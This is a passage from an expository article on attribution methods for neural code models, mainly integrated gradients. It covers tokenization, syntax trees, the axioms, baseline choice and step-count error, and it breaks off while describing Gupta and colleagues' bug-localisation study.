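# Attribution methods for neural code models and the limits of explaining single predictions

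## Neural code models, syntax trees and attribution scores

A neural code model is a neural network that takes source code as input or produces it. Examples range from small classifiers that sort student programs by the exercise they solve to the large language models that write code inside commercial programming tools. Training sets the network's numerical parameters, which number from tens of thousands to trillions, and reading them does not reveal why the network gave a particular answer. Attribution methods partly address this problem by giving each part of an input a number, the attribution score, which expresses how much that part contributed to a single prediction. The scores are easy to show as highlighting on a program listing. Whether they also support conclusions about the model in general depends partly on how programs are encoded as input to the network.

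### One function as text, tokens and tree

The C function below reverses the digits of a positive integer, turning 123 into 321. It is a tidied-up variant of a student program that *A Comparison of Code Embeddings and Beyond* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used in its comparison of eight code models.

```c
int reverse_digits(int n) {
    int r = 0;
    while (n > 0) {
        r = r * 10 + n % 10;
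        n = n / 10;
    }
    return r;
}
```

A compiler starts by splitting this text into units that the grammar of C defines, such as the keyword `while`, the identifier `reverse_digits` and the operator `%`. The text has 40 of these units, however the programmer spaces the lines. Language models usually split text differently. As *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) describes, a tokenizer usually learns which character sequences occur often in a large body of text and merges those, without regard to grammar. The resulting tokens are the smallest pieces of text a model reads, and a token may be half an identifier or several punctuation marks together. Leaving spaces aside, the first line of the function might become `int`, `reverse`, `_digits`, `(int`, `n`, `)`, `{`, or be split in some other way, since tokenizers' vocabularies differ considerably.

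Formatting also affects how code is split into tokens. In an example from Li and colleagues, `.factorial` becomes the tokens `.factor` and `ial`, but adding a space after the dot, which doesn't change what the program does, makes the dot and `factorial` separate tokens. A method that scores tokens therefore scores the two fragments in the first version separately, and someone must decide how to combine those scores into one for `factorial`.

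A compiler cuts the text into units and passes them to a parser, which builds an abstract syntax tree ("syntax tree" from here on). The tree below uses the node types that Bendersky lists in *_c_ast.cfg* for pycparser, a C parser written in Python. The branch for the function's parameter and return type is omitted to save space.

```
FuncDef
  Decl  reverse_digits
  Compound
    Decl  r
      TypeDecl
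        IdentifierType  int
      Constant  0
    While
      BinaryOp  >
        ID  n
        Constant  0
      Compound
        Assignment  =
          ID  r
          BinaryOp  +
            BinaryOp  *
              ID  r
              Constant  10
            BinaryOp  %
              ID  n
              Constant  10
        Assignment  =
          ID  n
          BinaryOp  /
            ID  n
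            Constant  10
    Return
      ID  r
```

The first word on each line is the node type, the node's grammatical category. *Basic Parsing*, in the manual for the Tree-sitter parsing library, links a node's type to the grammar rule the node represents. `Compound` stands for a block in braces. `While` always has two children, a condition and a statement, as Bendersky's *explore_ast.py* shows on a similar function. Constructs are inner nodes, and names and constants are mostly leaves. But pycparser stores operators as a property of the `BinaryOp` node, so `%` and `+` have the same node type although they do different things in this function. The semicolons and braces are missing because an abstract syntax tree drops such detail. Tree-sitter by default builds a concrete syntax tree, which keeps a node for every comma and parenthesis.

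Programmers can invent any number of identifiers, but the set of node types is small and fixed. Mou, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks over Tree Structures for Programming Language Processing*, counted only 44 in the version of pycparser they used. Node types therefore make it easy to compare programs that share no variable names, which is why some researchers average attribution scores by node type.

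A network can't compute directly with tokens or tree nodes, so the model looks up an embedding for each one, a list of numbers, often a few hundred long, that training adjusts. Ideally, similar items end up with similar embeddings. In an example from Mou and colleagues, `While` and `For` should lie close together because both are loops, and `ID` should lie elsewhere because it usually stands for some piece of data. Gradient-based attribution methods also depend on embeddings because they need intermediate points, which exist between the embeddings of `while` and `for` but not between the tokens themselves.

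### Models that read code

The simplest way to feed a program to a neural network is as a sequence of tokens. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, processes the tokens in order and updates a running state, and the state after the last token can represent the whole program. A transformer uses self-attention to update each token's vector with information from all the others. Both have to learn the grammar of C from examples.

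Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018) argued in *code2vec* that a model that starts from surface text needs a great deal of data just to relearn syntax that a parser could have supplied. Deep program analysis, on the other hand, ties the model to one language, or even to one task. Much of the research of the late 2010s looked for a compromise between the two, usually by using the syntax tree.

Mou and colleagues had already built a network, TBCNN, that works directly on the tree. It slides small pattern detectors over the tree, each covering a node and its children, and keeps each detector's strongest response anywhere in the tree, which turns a tree of any size into a list of fixed length. Han and colleagues point out that the original implementation discarded the leaves before this step, and the variable names with them. A misleading variable name therefore cannot affect that model's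 prediction, and an attribution method cannot assign a score to any variable name. Han and colleagues restored the leaves for their comparison, which also includes the tree models AutoenCODE, which merges nodes pair by pair from the leaves upwards, and ASTNN, which cuts the tree into one small subtree per statement and passes these in program order to a recurrent network.

The code2vec model splits a function's syntax tree into paths. Each path runs from one leaf up to a common ancestor and down to another leaf. In the statement `n = n / 10`, one path connects the first `n` to the `10` by going up from `ID` to `Assignment`, then down through `BinaryOp` to `Constant`. The model learns an embedding for each leaf value and each whole path, then takes a weighted average over all the paths in the function, using weights that it also learns.

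When each path has its own embedding, two paths that differ in one node start out as unrelated as any other two. *code2seq* (Alon, Levy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two Java methods that count how often a character occurs in a string, one with a do-while loop and one with a for loop. Some paths in the two methods differ only in the loop node. The code2seq model reads each path node by node, so what it has learnt about the shared nodes applies to both paths. It also splits names such as `ArrayList` into `Array` and `List`.

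A syntax tree records how a program is written but not how data moves through it. *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs* (Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi, 2017) therefore starts with the syntax tree and adds edges from each use of a variable to the places where the program could last have read or written it. In the digit-reversing function, the `r` after `return` gets an edge to the assignment inside the loop and another to the declaration at the top, since the loop may run zero times. The paper's gated graph neural network (GGNN) then passes information along the edges for several rounds.

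All of these networks are small by present standards. The versions that Han and colleagues built, with a vocabulary of 1,000 entries, had between 66,000 and about two million parameters, while CodeBERT has 125 million. In *CodeBERT*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) went back to plain token sequences and relied on more data instead of more structure. They trained a transformer on millions of functions, many paired with their documentation, in six programming languages. Training included recovering masked tokens and spotting tokens that a simpler model had swapped for plausible substitutes. After this pretraining, a comparatively short round of further training (fine-tuning) adapts the model to a particular task.

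Today's large language models also take tokens as input, but they are far larger than earlier models and can generate code, one token at a time. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) put the models' size at billions or even trillions of parameters and list code completion, program repair, summarization and test generation among their uses. These models don't take a syntax tree as input, so a researcher who wants scores by node type has to parse the program separately and match the tokens to the nodes afterwards.

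### Tasks, and the number that each one supplies

In classification by function, a model predicts what a program does. The usual dataset is POJ-104, which contains student solutions in C to 104 programming problems, and the model has to identify the problem each program solves. In clone detection, the model determines whether two programs do the same thing. Near-identical copies are the easiest to detect, and the hardest are Type-4 clones, which do the same thing with different syntax, such as `reverse_digits` and a recursive version of it. In code search, the model ranks candidate programs by how well they match a query in ordinary language.

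Other tasks involve finding faults in code. *On using distributed representations of source code* (2021) applies code2vec to detecting security vulnerabilities in C functions. Allamanis and colleagues used their model to detect variable misuse, where a programmer has written one variable but meant another of the same type, a mistake that compilers accept. Generation covers any task in which the model writes code, such as producing it from a description, translating it from Java to Python, or correcting a faulty function.

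An attribution score is computed for one numerical output on one input. Most tasks have an obvious output to use, but the person who runs the method still chooses it.

| Task | A number that attribution can explain |
|---|---|
| Classification by function | Probability of one class, such as "reverses digits" |
| Clone detection | Probability that the two programs are clones |
| Code search | Similarity between the query and one program |
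| Vulnerability detection | Probability that the function is vulnerable |
| Generation | Probability of one particular next token |

Suppose a classifier gives the program `reverse_digits` a probability of 0.9 for the class "reverses digits", and an attribution method returns scores of +0.3 for `%`, +0.2 for `while` and −0.05 for `return`. A positive score means that the token raised the probability, and a negative score means that it lowered it. The scores may all change if the method is applied to the class "tests for palindromes" instead, even though the program and the model stay the same. The `%` could well score high again, because a palindrome test also takes numbers apart digit by digit. So a high score for one class does not show that the token distinguishes that class from similar ones.

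Attribution methods compute scores in different ways. Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the model's gradient along a path from a baseline input, which represents the absence of information, to the actual input. Other methods remove parts of the program and measure how the model's output changes.

### What people want from the scores

Finding bugs is the most direct use of attribution scores. A defect predictor that only flags a file leaves the developer to search it, and *Towards Human-interpretable Explanation in Code Clone Detection using LLM-based Post Hoc Explainer* (2025) cites work that uses explanations to narrow the search to lines or tokens. However, the token that most raised the probability of "buggy" may be a call that often appears near bugs rather than the bug itself.

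Vitale and colleagues describe a developer who can either accept a language model's code suggestion blindly or check all of it and lose the time the tool was supposed to save. They want trust in generated code to rest on evidence, and they hope attribution scores will also help people debug odd behaviour and improve their prompts. They think scores for single tokens serve these purposes badly because developers do not think one token at a time, so they prefer scores for larger units, such as a method signature or one requirement in a prompt. Even these scores can be ambiguous. If a requirement gets almost no credit, the model may have ignored it, or it may have met the requirement but would have done so without being told.

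Researchers also hope to use attribution scores to find shortcuts. For example, a vulnerability detector could learn that functions from one carelessly written project tend to be vulnerable, and recognise the project by a prefix in its names. Its accuracy would still look fine on test data from the same projects. High scores on the prefix and low scores on the memory operations would be a warning sign, but scores for one function can't establish that the detector generally relies on the prefix. That would require testing it on many functions, including some without the prefix.

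*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Software Development Lifecycle* (2025) uses a classification from earlier work in which a local explanation covers a single prediction and a global one covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Attribution scores are local by construction. For example, "The `%` raised the probability of 'reverses digits' for this function" is a local explanation. "This classifier recognises digit-reversing programs by their arithmetic and hardly uses variable names" is global, and it could be false even if the local statement is true.

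A second distinction, drawn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), is between plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the way the model reaches its answer. A picture of `reverse_digits` with the loop body in bright red is plausible because any programmer can see that the loop reverses the digits. If the model relied on the word `reverse` in the function's name instead, the picture is not faithful. Conversely, a picture that highlights only the function's name looks like a failure of the method, but it may accurately reflect a model that has learnt to rely on names. I think readers are tempted to confuse plausibility with faithfulness whenever they already know the right answer, in code or elsewhere.

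## How integrated gradients computes a score

### Gradients and saturation

The simplest attribution score is the model's gradient. If $F$ is the output to explain and $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ are the numerical inputs, the partial derivative $\partial F/\partial x_1$ measures how fast $F$ changes when $x_1$ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. The gradient is the list of all these derivatives. It takes little computation, because a forward pass through the network gives the output and a backward pass, which is also used in training, then gives all the derivatives at once.

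A common refinement, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the value of its input. In a linear model such as $F = 3x_1 + 2x_2$, each product is exactly the amount that input adds to the output. Neural networks are not linear, and both the plain gradient and gradient times input can fail badly where the output has levelled off.

Suppose a classifier recognises digit-reversing programs by two tokens, `for` and `%`, and either one is enough. Let $x_1$ be 1 if `for` is present and 0 if it is absent, and let $x_2$ do the same for `%`. The function

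$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$$

behaves this way. It equals 0 with neither token and 1 with either or both. Its derivatives are $1 - x_2$ for `for` and $1 - x_1$ for `%`, so for a program that contains both tokens the gradient is (0, 0), and so is gradient times input. The two tokens that raised the output from 0 to 1 get no credit at all. Deleting one token at a time doesn't help here either, because the remaining token keeps the output at 1.

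This problem is called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of a function with one input, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so at $x = 2$ the gradient is 0 even though only $x$ could have raised the output. Classifiers that are almost certain of their answer have much the same problem, because a probability can't exceed 1 and its gradient shrinks close to 1.

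### The formula

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who wrote that paper, solved the problem by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline input to the real one, including the stretch where the output is still rising:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x$ is the real input and $x'$ is the baseline input. As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, so the integral is the average derivative along that line. Multiplying it by $x_i - x'_i$, the change in input $i$, turns an average rate into an amount, just as multiplying average speed by travel time gives distance. An input that has the same value in $x$ and $x'$ scores 0, even if its gradient is large.

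In the two-token example, the baseline is (0, 0), the input is (1, 1) and the points on the line are $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The derivative for `for` is $1 - \alpha$, which falls from 1 to 0 along the line and averages 0.5. `for` therefore scores 0.5, and the same calculation gives `%` 0.5 too. The scores add up to 1, which equals $F(1,1) - F(0,0)$. This is completeness, and it follows from the chain rule. At any point on the line, the sum over all inputs of the derivatives times the distances is the rate at which $F$ is changing. Integrating that rate along the line gives the total change in $F$.

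For a real network nobody can solve the integral on paper, so a program evaluates the gradient at $m$ points and averages. The original paper uses a right-hand Riemann sum, which cuts the line into $m$ equal steps and takes the gradient at the end of each:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With ten steps, the derivatives for `for` are 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0, and their average is 0.45. For $m$ steps, the score is $0.5 - 1/(2m)$.

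| Steps | Score of each token | Sum of scores | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.475 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.99 | 1% |

The sum is too low because the derivative keeps falling and the right-hand rule uses its value at the end of each step, where it is lowest. Using the value at the midpoint of each step would give exactly 0.5, even with one step, but only because this derivative is linear.

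### From embeddings to token scores

In a real code model a token is a row of embedding entries instead of a single 0 or 1, and the method treats every entry as a separate input. The whole procedure is short:

```
x = embeddings of the program      # one row per token
b = embeddings of the baseline     # same shape as x
total = 0
for k in 1, 2, ..., m:
    point = b + (k / m) * (x - b)
    total = total + gradient of F at point
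entry_scores = (x - b) * total / m
token_scores = sum of each row of entry_scores
```

Only the token embeddings change, and everything else about the input stays fixed. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), for example, keeps the original token positions and the mask that marks padding. The user can also hold some tokens fixed. To explain a clone detector, Han and colleagues kept one program of the pair fixed and moved the other from the baseline to its real embeddings, so the scores show which parts of the second program made it look like a clone of the first.

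The final step combines the scores of a token's embedding entries into one score, and the method used can change how tokens rank. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) sums the entries, which is the only common choice that keeps completeness. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) uses the mean and the L2 norm instead. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares, so it is never negative. Suppose `%` has three embedding entries with scores of +0.20, −0.05 and +0.15, and `return` has +0.20, −0.22 and −0.03. The sums are +0.30 and −0.05. The L2 norms are 0.25 and 0.30, which put `return` ahead of `%` and hide that `return` lowered the output on balance. Achara and colleagues use L2 norms to rank tokens and signed sums to check the arithmetic.

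For a model that reads a syntax tree, the rows belong to tree nodes. Gupta, Kanade and Shevade (2019), in *Deep Learning for Bug-Localization in Student Programs*, trained a network to predict whether a student's C program would pass a given test, with 24 embedding entries per node. When the network correctly predicted a failure, they applied integrated gradients, using a similar correct program as the baseline. They averaged the scores over each node's entries, then over the nodes on each line. Every node has the same number of entries, so the first average only rescales the scores. The second can change the ranking, because a long line with one high-scoring node and many neutral ones gets a low average.

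The code2vec and code2seq models need an extra stage. Han and colleagues computed scores for the paths through the syntax tree and then passed each path's score on to its nodes. They point out that a low score for an important path can lower the score of every token on it.

### Steps, errors and cost

The number of steps needed depends on how abruptly the gradient changes along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the output change, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Captum, a widely used attribution library, defaults to 50 steps, according to its *Integrated Gradients* documentation page, and places the points by Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which is very accurate for smooth functions. Some recent papers use fewer steps. *Is Reasoning Always Useful?* (2026) uses 16, and *LIG* (2026) typically uses 32 on the language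 model BERT.

Sixteen steps can be far too few to approximate the integral accurately. In *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, Swain and Singhi (2024) measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output for the image classifier InceptionV3 on about 40,000 images.

| Steps | Gap, relative to the output change |
|---|---|
| 16 | 71% |
| 32 | 37% |
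| 64 | 17% |
| 128 | 7% |

The gradients changed fastest about a tenth of the way along the line, where the picture first becomes bright enough for the model to detect. Placing more of the points where the gradients change fast cut the gap at 16 steps to 40%. By contrast, *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which uses a variant that scores whole paths through an image network, reports a gap of less than 1% even at the smallest number of steps tested. A step count that works for one model clearly can't be assumed to work for another, and these figures come from image models, so anyone explaining a code model has to check the gap again.

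The check takes only two forward passes, one for the real input and one for the baseline. Captum can return the gap alongside the scores. For a smooth function, *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the numerical error in the integral of the total change. The gap can be small even when individual scores are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Swain and Singhi therefore treat it as a lower bound on the true error.

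A stable token ranking does not show that the scores add up to the correct total. Achara and colleagues tested Expected Gradients, a variant that randomly samples baseline inputs and points on the line, on four synthetic questions. Taking more samples hardly changed the order of the tokens (the median rank correlation was 0.995), but the scores missed their total by a median of 0.065 on an output that runs from 0 to 1, well above their tolerance of 0.01. Ordinary integrated gradients, with one aligned baseline per question and many more points on each line, reduced the largest gap to about 0.00001. A highlighted listing may therefore look stable even when its scores are inaccurate, which matters when someone adds the scores or averages them over programs.

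*IG-Lens* (2026), which divides an output among a network's layers, avoids the gap by assigning each step the actual change in output over that step. This makes the total exact for any number of steps, but users can no longer tell from the gap when the steps are too coarse.

Every step needs one forward and one backward pass, so the total computation is roughly the number of steps times the computation for one gradient, as *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) sets out. With Captum's default of 50 steps, one program takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes. Scoring all 52,000 programs in POJ-104 for one class each would take 2.6 million of each, although a computer with enough memory can run many in parallel. The number of passes doesn't depend on how many tokens the program has, whereas deleting tokens one at a time takes a forward pass per token. Explaining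 a second class or a second generated token requires a new run.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method by listing properties that any attribution method should have, which they call axioms, and showing that earlier methods lacked some of them. One axiom, sensitivity, has two parts, and later authors usually call the second part "dummy".

| Axiom | Requirement | Example of what it rules out |
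|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and the baseline differ in one feature only and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score | The plain gradient, which saturates |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output scores 0 | Dividing the output change equally among all tokens |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same scores | DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation |
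| Completeness | The scores add up to the output change | Token scores based on L2 norms |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores | Giving the whole change to the top-scoring token |
| Symmetry | Two interchangeable features with equal values and equal baseline values get equal scores | Switching tokens on in a fixed order |

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass a score backwards through the network layer by layer, using finite differences or similar rules instead of derivatives. The chain rule doesn't hold for such differences, so the scores can depend on how the network's designer split a calculation into layers.

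The choice of a straight line needs justification, because other paths also give complete scores. If we start from (0, 0) and switch on `for` first, the output rises from 0 to 1 and `for` gets full credit. Switching on `%` then changes nothing, so the scores are (1, 0), which is just as complete as (0.5, 0.5). The opposite order gives (0, 1). Every path from the baseline to the input defines a path method, which divides the same total in its own way.

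Completeness also has conditions. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found that the original proof didn't cover networks with ReLU units, whose derivatives are undefined at some points. They proved completeness for functions whose steepness has an upper limit and whose derivatives exist almost everywhere on the line. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ fails the second condition. It has the same values as $F$ for all four combinations of present and absent tokens, but its partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so integrated gradients can't compute scores for it. The proof also doesn't cover models whose output can jump, such as a mixture-of-experts model that sends the input to a different subnetwork partway along the line.

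### The uniqueness claim and its repair

The original paper also claimed that integrated gradients is the only practical choice. It argued that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness together, and that among single-path methods, only the one that follows a straight line preserves symmetry. Both parts of this argument turned out to need an extra assumption.

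The claim about path methods came from Eric Friedman's theorem on cost sharing, where several parties split the cost of meeting their demands, greater demand never lowers the cost, and nobody pays a negative share. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) pointed out that neither restriction holds for neural networks, since a token can lower the output, and that the claim is false as stated. If negative scores are allowed, paths that double back also satisfy all four axioms. In the two-token example, one such path goes once round the square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). It gives `for` a score of 2 and `%` a score of −1. These add up to 1 as they should, but `%` gets a negative score even though adding it never lowers $F$.

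Lundstrom and colleagues excluded such paths with a new axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if moving any input from its baseline value towards its real value never lowers the output. The remaining methods are weighted averages over paths along which no input moves back towards its baseline value. They include integrated gradients and the Shapley value from game theory, which averages over every order of switching the features on.

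The symmetry argument fails for a different reason. Lerma and Lucas noticed that the axiom restricts the path only when two features share both a baseline value and an actual value. They constructed a path that is straight in those cases and curved in others, yet still satisfies the axiom. They call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to prefer it to a straight line. Still, two embedding entries in a code model will rarely share both values, let alone be interchangeable, so symmetry alone barely restricts the choice of path for such models.

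Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, closed this gap with an axiom called affine scale invariance. If a model takes a temperature, converting it from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjusting the model to match must not change the scores. Among single paths that never double back, only the straight line satisfies both this axiom and symmetry. The paper also proves that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies some other sets of axioms, including one based on proportional shares. A user who rejects the extra axioms has no reason to accept the conclusion. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also think it unlikely that there is a single best attribution method.

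### The case for the method, and its limits

Defenders of integrated gradients mostly cite its practicality. It works on any network that supplies gradients, without changes to the network, and takes a few lines of code. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because no experimental test they could think of could separate the effects of a poor attribution method, a badly behaved model, and altering the input. Axioms at least rule out some known failures before anyone interprets a picture.

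Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a blog post from an AI safety organisation that applied the method to networks' hidden layers, gives a geometric argument for the straight line. The individual coordinates of a hidden layer have no special meaning, so an analyst may rotate them until the layer's activation vector lies along a single axis. That axis should then get the whole score, and the inactive axes should get nothing. Only the straight line gives this result in every case. The argument seems just as reasonable for embeddings, but it starts from Friedman's theorem and so needs the same correction as the original claim. One reader of the post objected to completeness itself, arguing that no sensible method can provide it. The reply, offered without much confidence, was that scores with no fixed total hardly count as attributions.

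The axioms constrain the scores, but a user who accepts every axiom may still get scores that don't answer their question. For example, a developer may want to know whether the classifier would still recognise a program without its `for`. The table below compares four possible classifiers, all of which output 0 when both tokens are absent.

| Function | Only `for` | Only `%` | Both | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
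| $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| $x_1x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| $x_1 + x_2 - x_1^3x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.25, 0.75) |

Removing `for` leaves the output of $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ at 1, reduces that of $x_1x_2$ to 0 and halves that of $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, yet integrated gradients gives `for` a score of 0.5 in all three cases. The scores divide the total between the tokens without showing whether the tokens can replace each other, depend on each other or act separately. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between features or the logic the network uses.

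The functions in the first and last rows give the same output for every possible program, but their scores differ. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive the rule that causes this: integrated gradients divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, so `for` gets three quarters of the subtracted term $x_1^3x_2$ and `%` gets one quarter. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent the difference, because the two functions differ at the points in between, where a token is partly present. No programmer can write a program with a partly present token, but the scores depend on how the model responds to one.

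Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the scores are useful for a particular purpose. Gupta and colleagues found that the highest-scoring lines matched the actual bugs more accurately, in most comparisons, than the lines chosen by three other techniques, two of which compared passing and failing runs of the program.

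## Choosing the baseline input for a program

Integrated gradients takes the change in output between the baseline input and the real program and divides it among the tokens, so the scores depend on the baseline. For example, the classifier for digit-reversing programs outputs 1 if it sees either `for` or `%`. When a program contains both, each token scores 0.5 from a baseline with neither. From a baseline that already contains `for`, both score 0, because `for` doesn't change along the path and adding `%` leaves the output at 1. Both results are correct, since each compares the program with a different baseline.

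For images, the usual baseline is a black picture, which has as many pixels as the original and shows nothing. Source code has no obvious equivalent. An empty file has no tokens, but the method needs a baseline embedding for every token in the program. Spaces aren't neutral either, because in Python they mark which statements belong to a loop. Users therefore have to pick a substitute, and their choice determines what the attributions measure.

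| Baseline input | Question that the scores answer |
|---|---|
| All-zero embeddings | Why does the output differ from the output for vectors of zeros? |
| Padding tokens | Why does it differ from the output for filler of the same length? |
| Mask tokens | Why does it differ from the output when every token is hidden? |
| A similar real program | Why does the model treat these two programs differently? |

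### Zeros, padding and masks

All-zero embeddings are the easiest baseline because they work with any model, and they are still used for language models, for example in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026). But unlike a pixel value of zero, which means no light, a zero in an embedding has no particular meaning, and the zero vector may lie near the embedding of a real token.

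Padding is the filler that brings inputs to equal length. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues that it has the same weakness as zeros because training doesn't adjust its embedding, which may even be all zeros. The embedding could therefore be close to some words and far from others. Enguehard prefers the mask token. Models such as BERT learn to fill in masked words during training, so the mask's embedding should ideally be as close to one word as to any other. CodeBERT was also trained on masked tokens, so the mask token is available as a baseline for code too. GPT-2 and similar models have no mask token, so Enguehard uses padding for them.

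In Enguehard's tests on three language models that classify film reviews, ordinary integrated gradients did much better with a baseline of mask tokens than with one of padding tokens. Part of the improvement may come from the tests, which mask the highest-scoring words and measure how much the prediction changes, giving an advantage to a method that starts from masked words. A fully masked program is also unusual input for a model that saw only partly masked text in training.

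A baseline input can also keep some tokens as they are. For a model that writes answers to questions, Nguyen used a baseline that kept the real embeddings of the words the model had already written. Those words then score exactly 0, and the total score is divided among the prompt's tokens. Switching from an all-zero baseline to this one replaced nearly half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens, on average over 120 questions.

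### Points that match no token

The straight path from any baseline to the input passes through points that match no token, such as the one halfway between `while` and the zero vector. The network was not trained on such points, so its gradients there may be misleading.

Sanyal and Ren, in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, responded by moving the path closer to real words. Their method starts at the real word's embedding and searches its nearest neighbours for an anchor word. It then adjusts every entry of the anchor's embedding that doesn't lie between those of the real word and the baseline, uses the adjusted vector as the next point, and resumes the search from the anchor. In a code model, a path from `while` might pass near `for`. The adjustment moves each point off its anchor, so the points are closer to words but don't coincide with them. For the model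 DistilBERT on one set of film reviews, the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.229.

Sanyal and Ren reported that, with padding as the baseline input, their discretized method outperformed ordinary integrated gradients and three other gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. When Enguehard repeated the comparison with masks as the baseline, the advantage disappeared. On comprehensiveness, the drop in the predicted class's probability when the top 20% of words are removed, ordinary integrated gradients won in all nine combinations, for example by 0.345 to 0.287 for BERT on the same reviews. The choice of baseline token therefore seems to matter more than keeping the path near real words, although Enguehard tested only one of the two discretized variants and gave it 30 steps against 50. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy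 and Kundu (2024) propose another path that stays near real words and report that it beats existing methods on almost all measures for sentiment and question answering. None of these experiments used source code.

Enguehard sees a different problem with the path. Ordinary integrated gradients moves all the words at once, so the model reads whole sentences of half-formed words, whose combined meaning may be nothing like the original. Sequential integrated gradients moves one word at a time from the mask to its real embedding and leaves every other word in place. If $\bar{x}^i$ is the input with only token $i$ masked, the scores of that token's embedding entries add up to

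$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i)$$

The right-hand side is how much the output drops when token $i$ is masked. Enguehard then divides all the scores by a common factor, which doesn't affect their order. Apart from numerical error, the method therefore ranks tokens in the same order as masking them one by one, which needs no gradients.

This changes what the scores mean. Sequential integrated gradients can distinguish the three classifiers below, which ordinary integrated gradients couldn't. The scores are given before the common division and use an absent token as the mask.

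| Function | Relation between the tokens | Ordinary scores | Sequential scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ | Either is enough | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| $x_1x_2$ | Both are necessary | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | They act separately | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The drawback is that the scores no longer add up to the output change, which is 1 in every row. In the top row, two tokens that can replace each other both get no credit, which is the failure integrated gradients was meant to fix. Such redundancy is common in programs. For example, a function's name, its loop and its arithmetic may all indicate the same class.

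On BERT, sequential integrated gradients raised comprehensiveness from 0.345 to 0.392, and it did better than ordinary integrated gradients in most of Enguehard's other comparisons. These results are less surprising because the method's scores measure the effect of masking, and the tests also mask words. The computation grows with the length of the input. Han and colleagues count an average of 569 tokens per program in POJ-104, so 50 steps per token would take about 28,000 forward and backward passes for one program. Masking each token directly would take 570 forward passes.

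The points along the path also cause a problem in mixture-of-experts models, whose output can jump when the choice of subnetworks changes. Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the output change for one such model on 60 questions. The median gap was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Locking the choice of subnetworks to the one made for the real input reduced the gap to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. However, the scores then describe the locked model, which matches the original at the real input but may differ elsewhere on the path.

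### A correct program as the baseline input

Using a real program as the baseline avoids having to decide what input represents "no code". Gupta and colleagues did this in 2019 to find bugs in students' C programs, after all-zero embeddings didn't work for the task. A likely reason is that the scores were meant to explain a predicted failure, and there is no particular reason a network would predict that an all-zero input will pass.

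Gupta and colleagues used data from an introductory course with 29 exercises and 231 tests written by the instructors. The network received each test only as a number, without its input or expected output, so it could learn only which patterns of code tend to go with failure. They encoded each program's syntax tree as a table with one row for each inner node and its children, and the network's pattern detectors covered one or three rows at a time. They also replaced the names of variables and functions with placeholders so the network could not rely on them.

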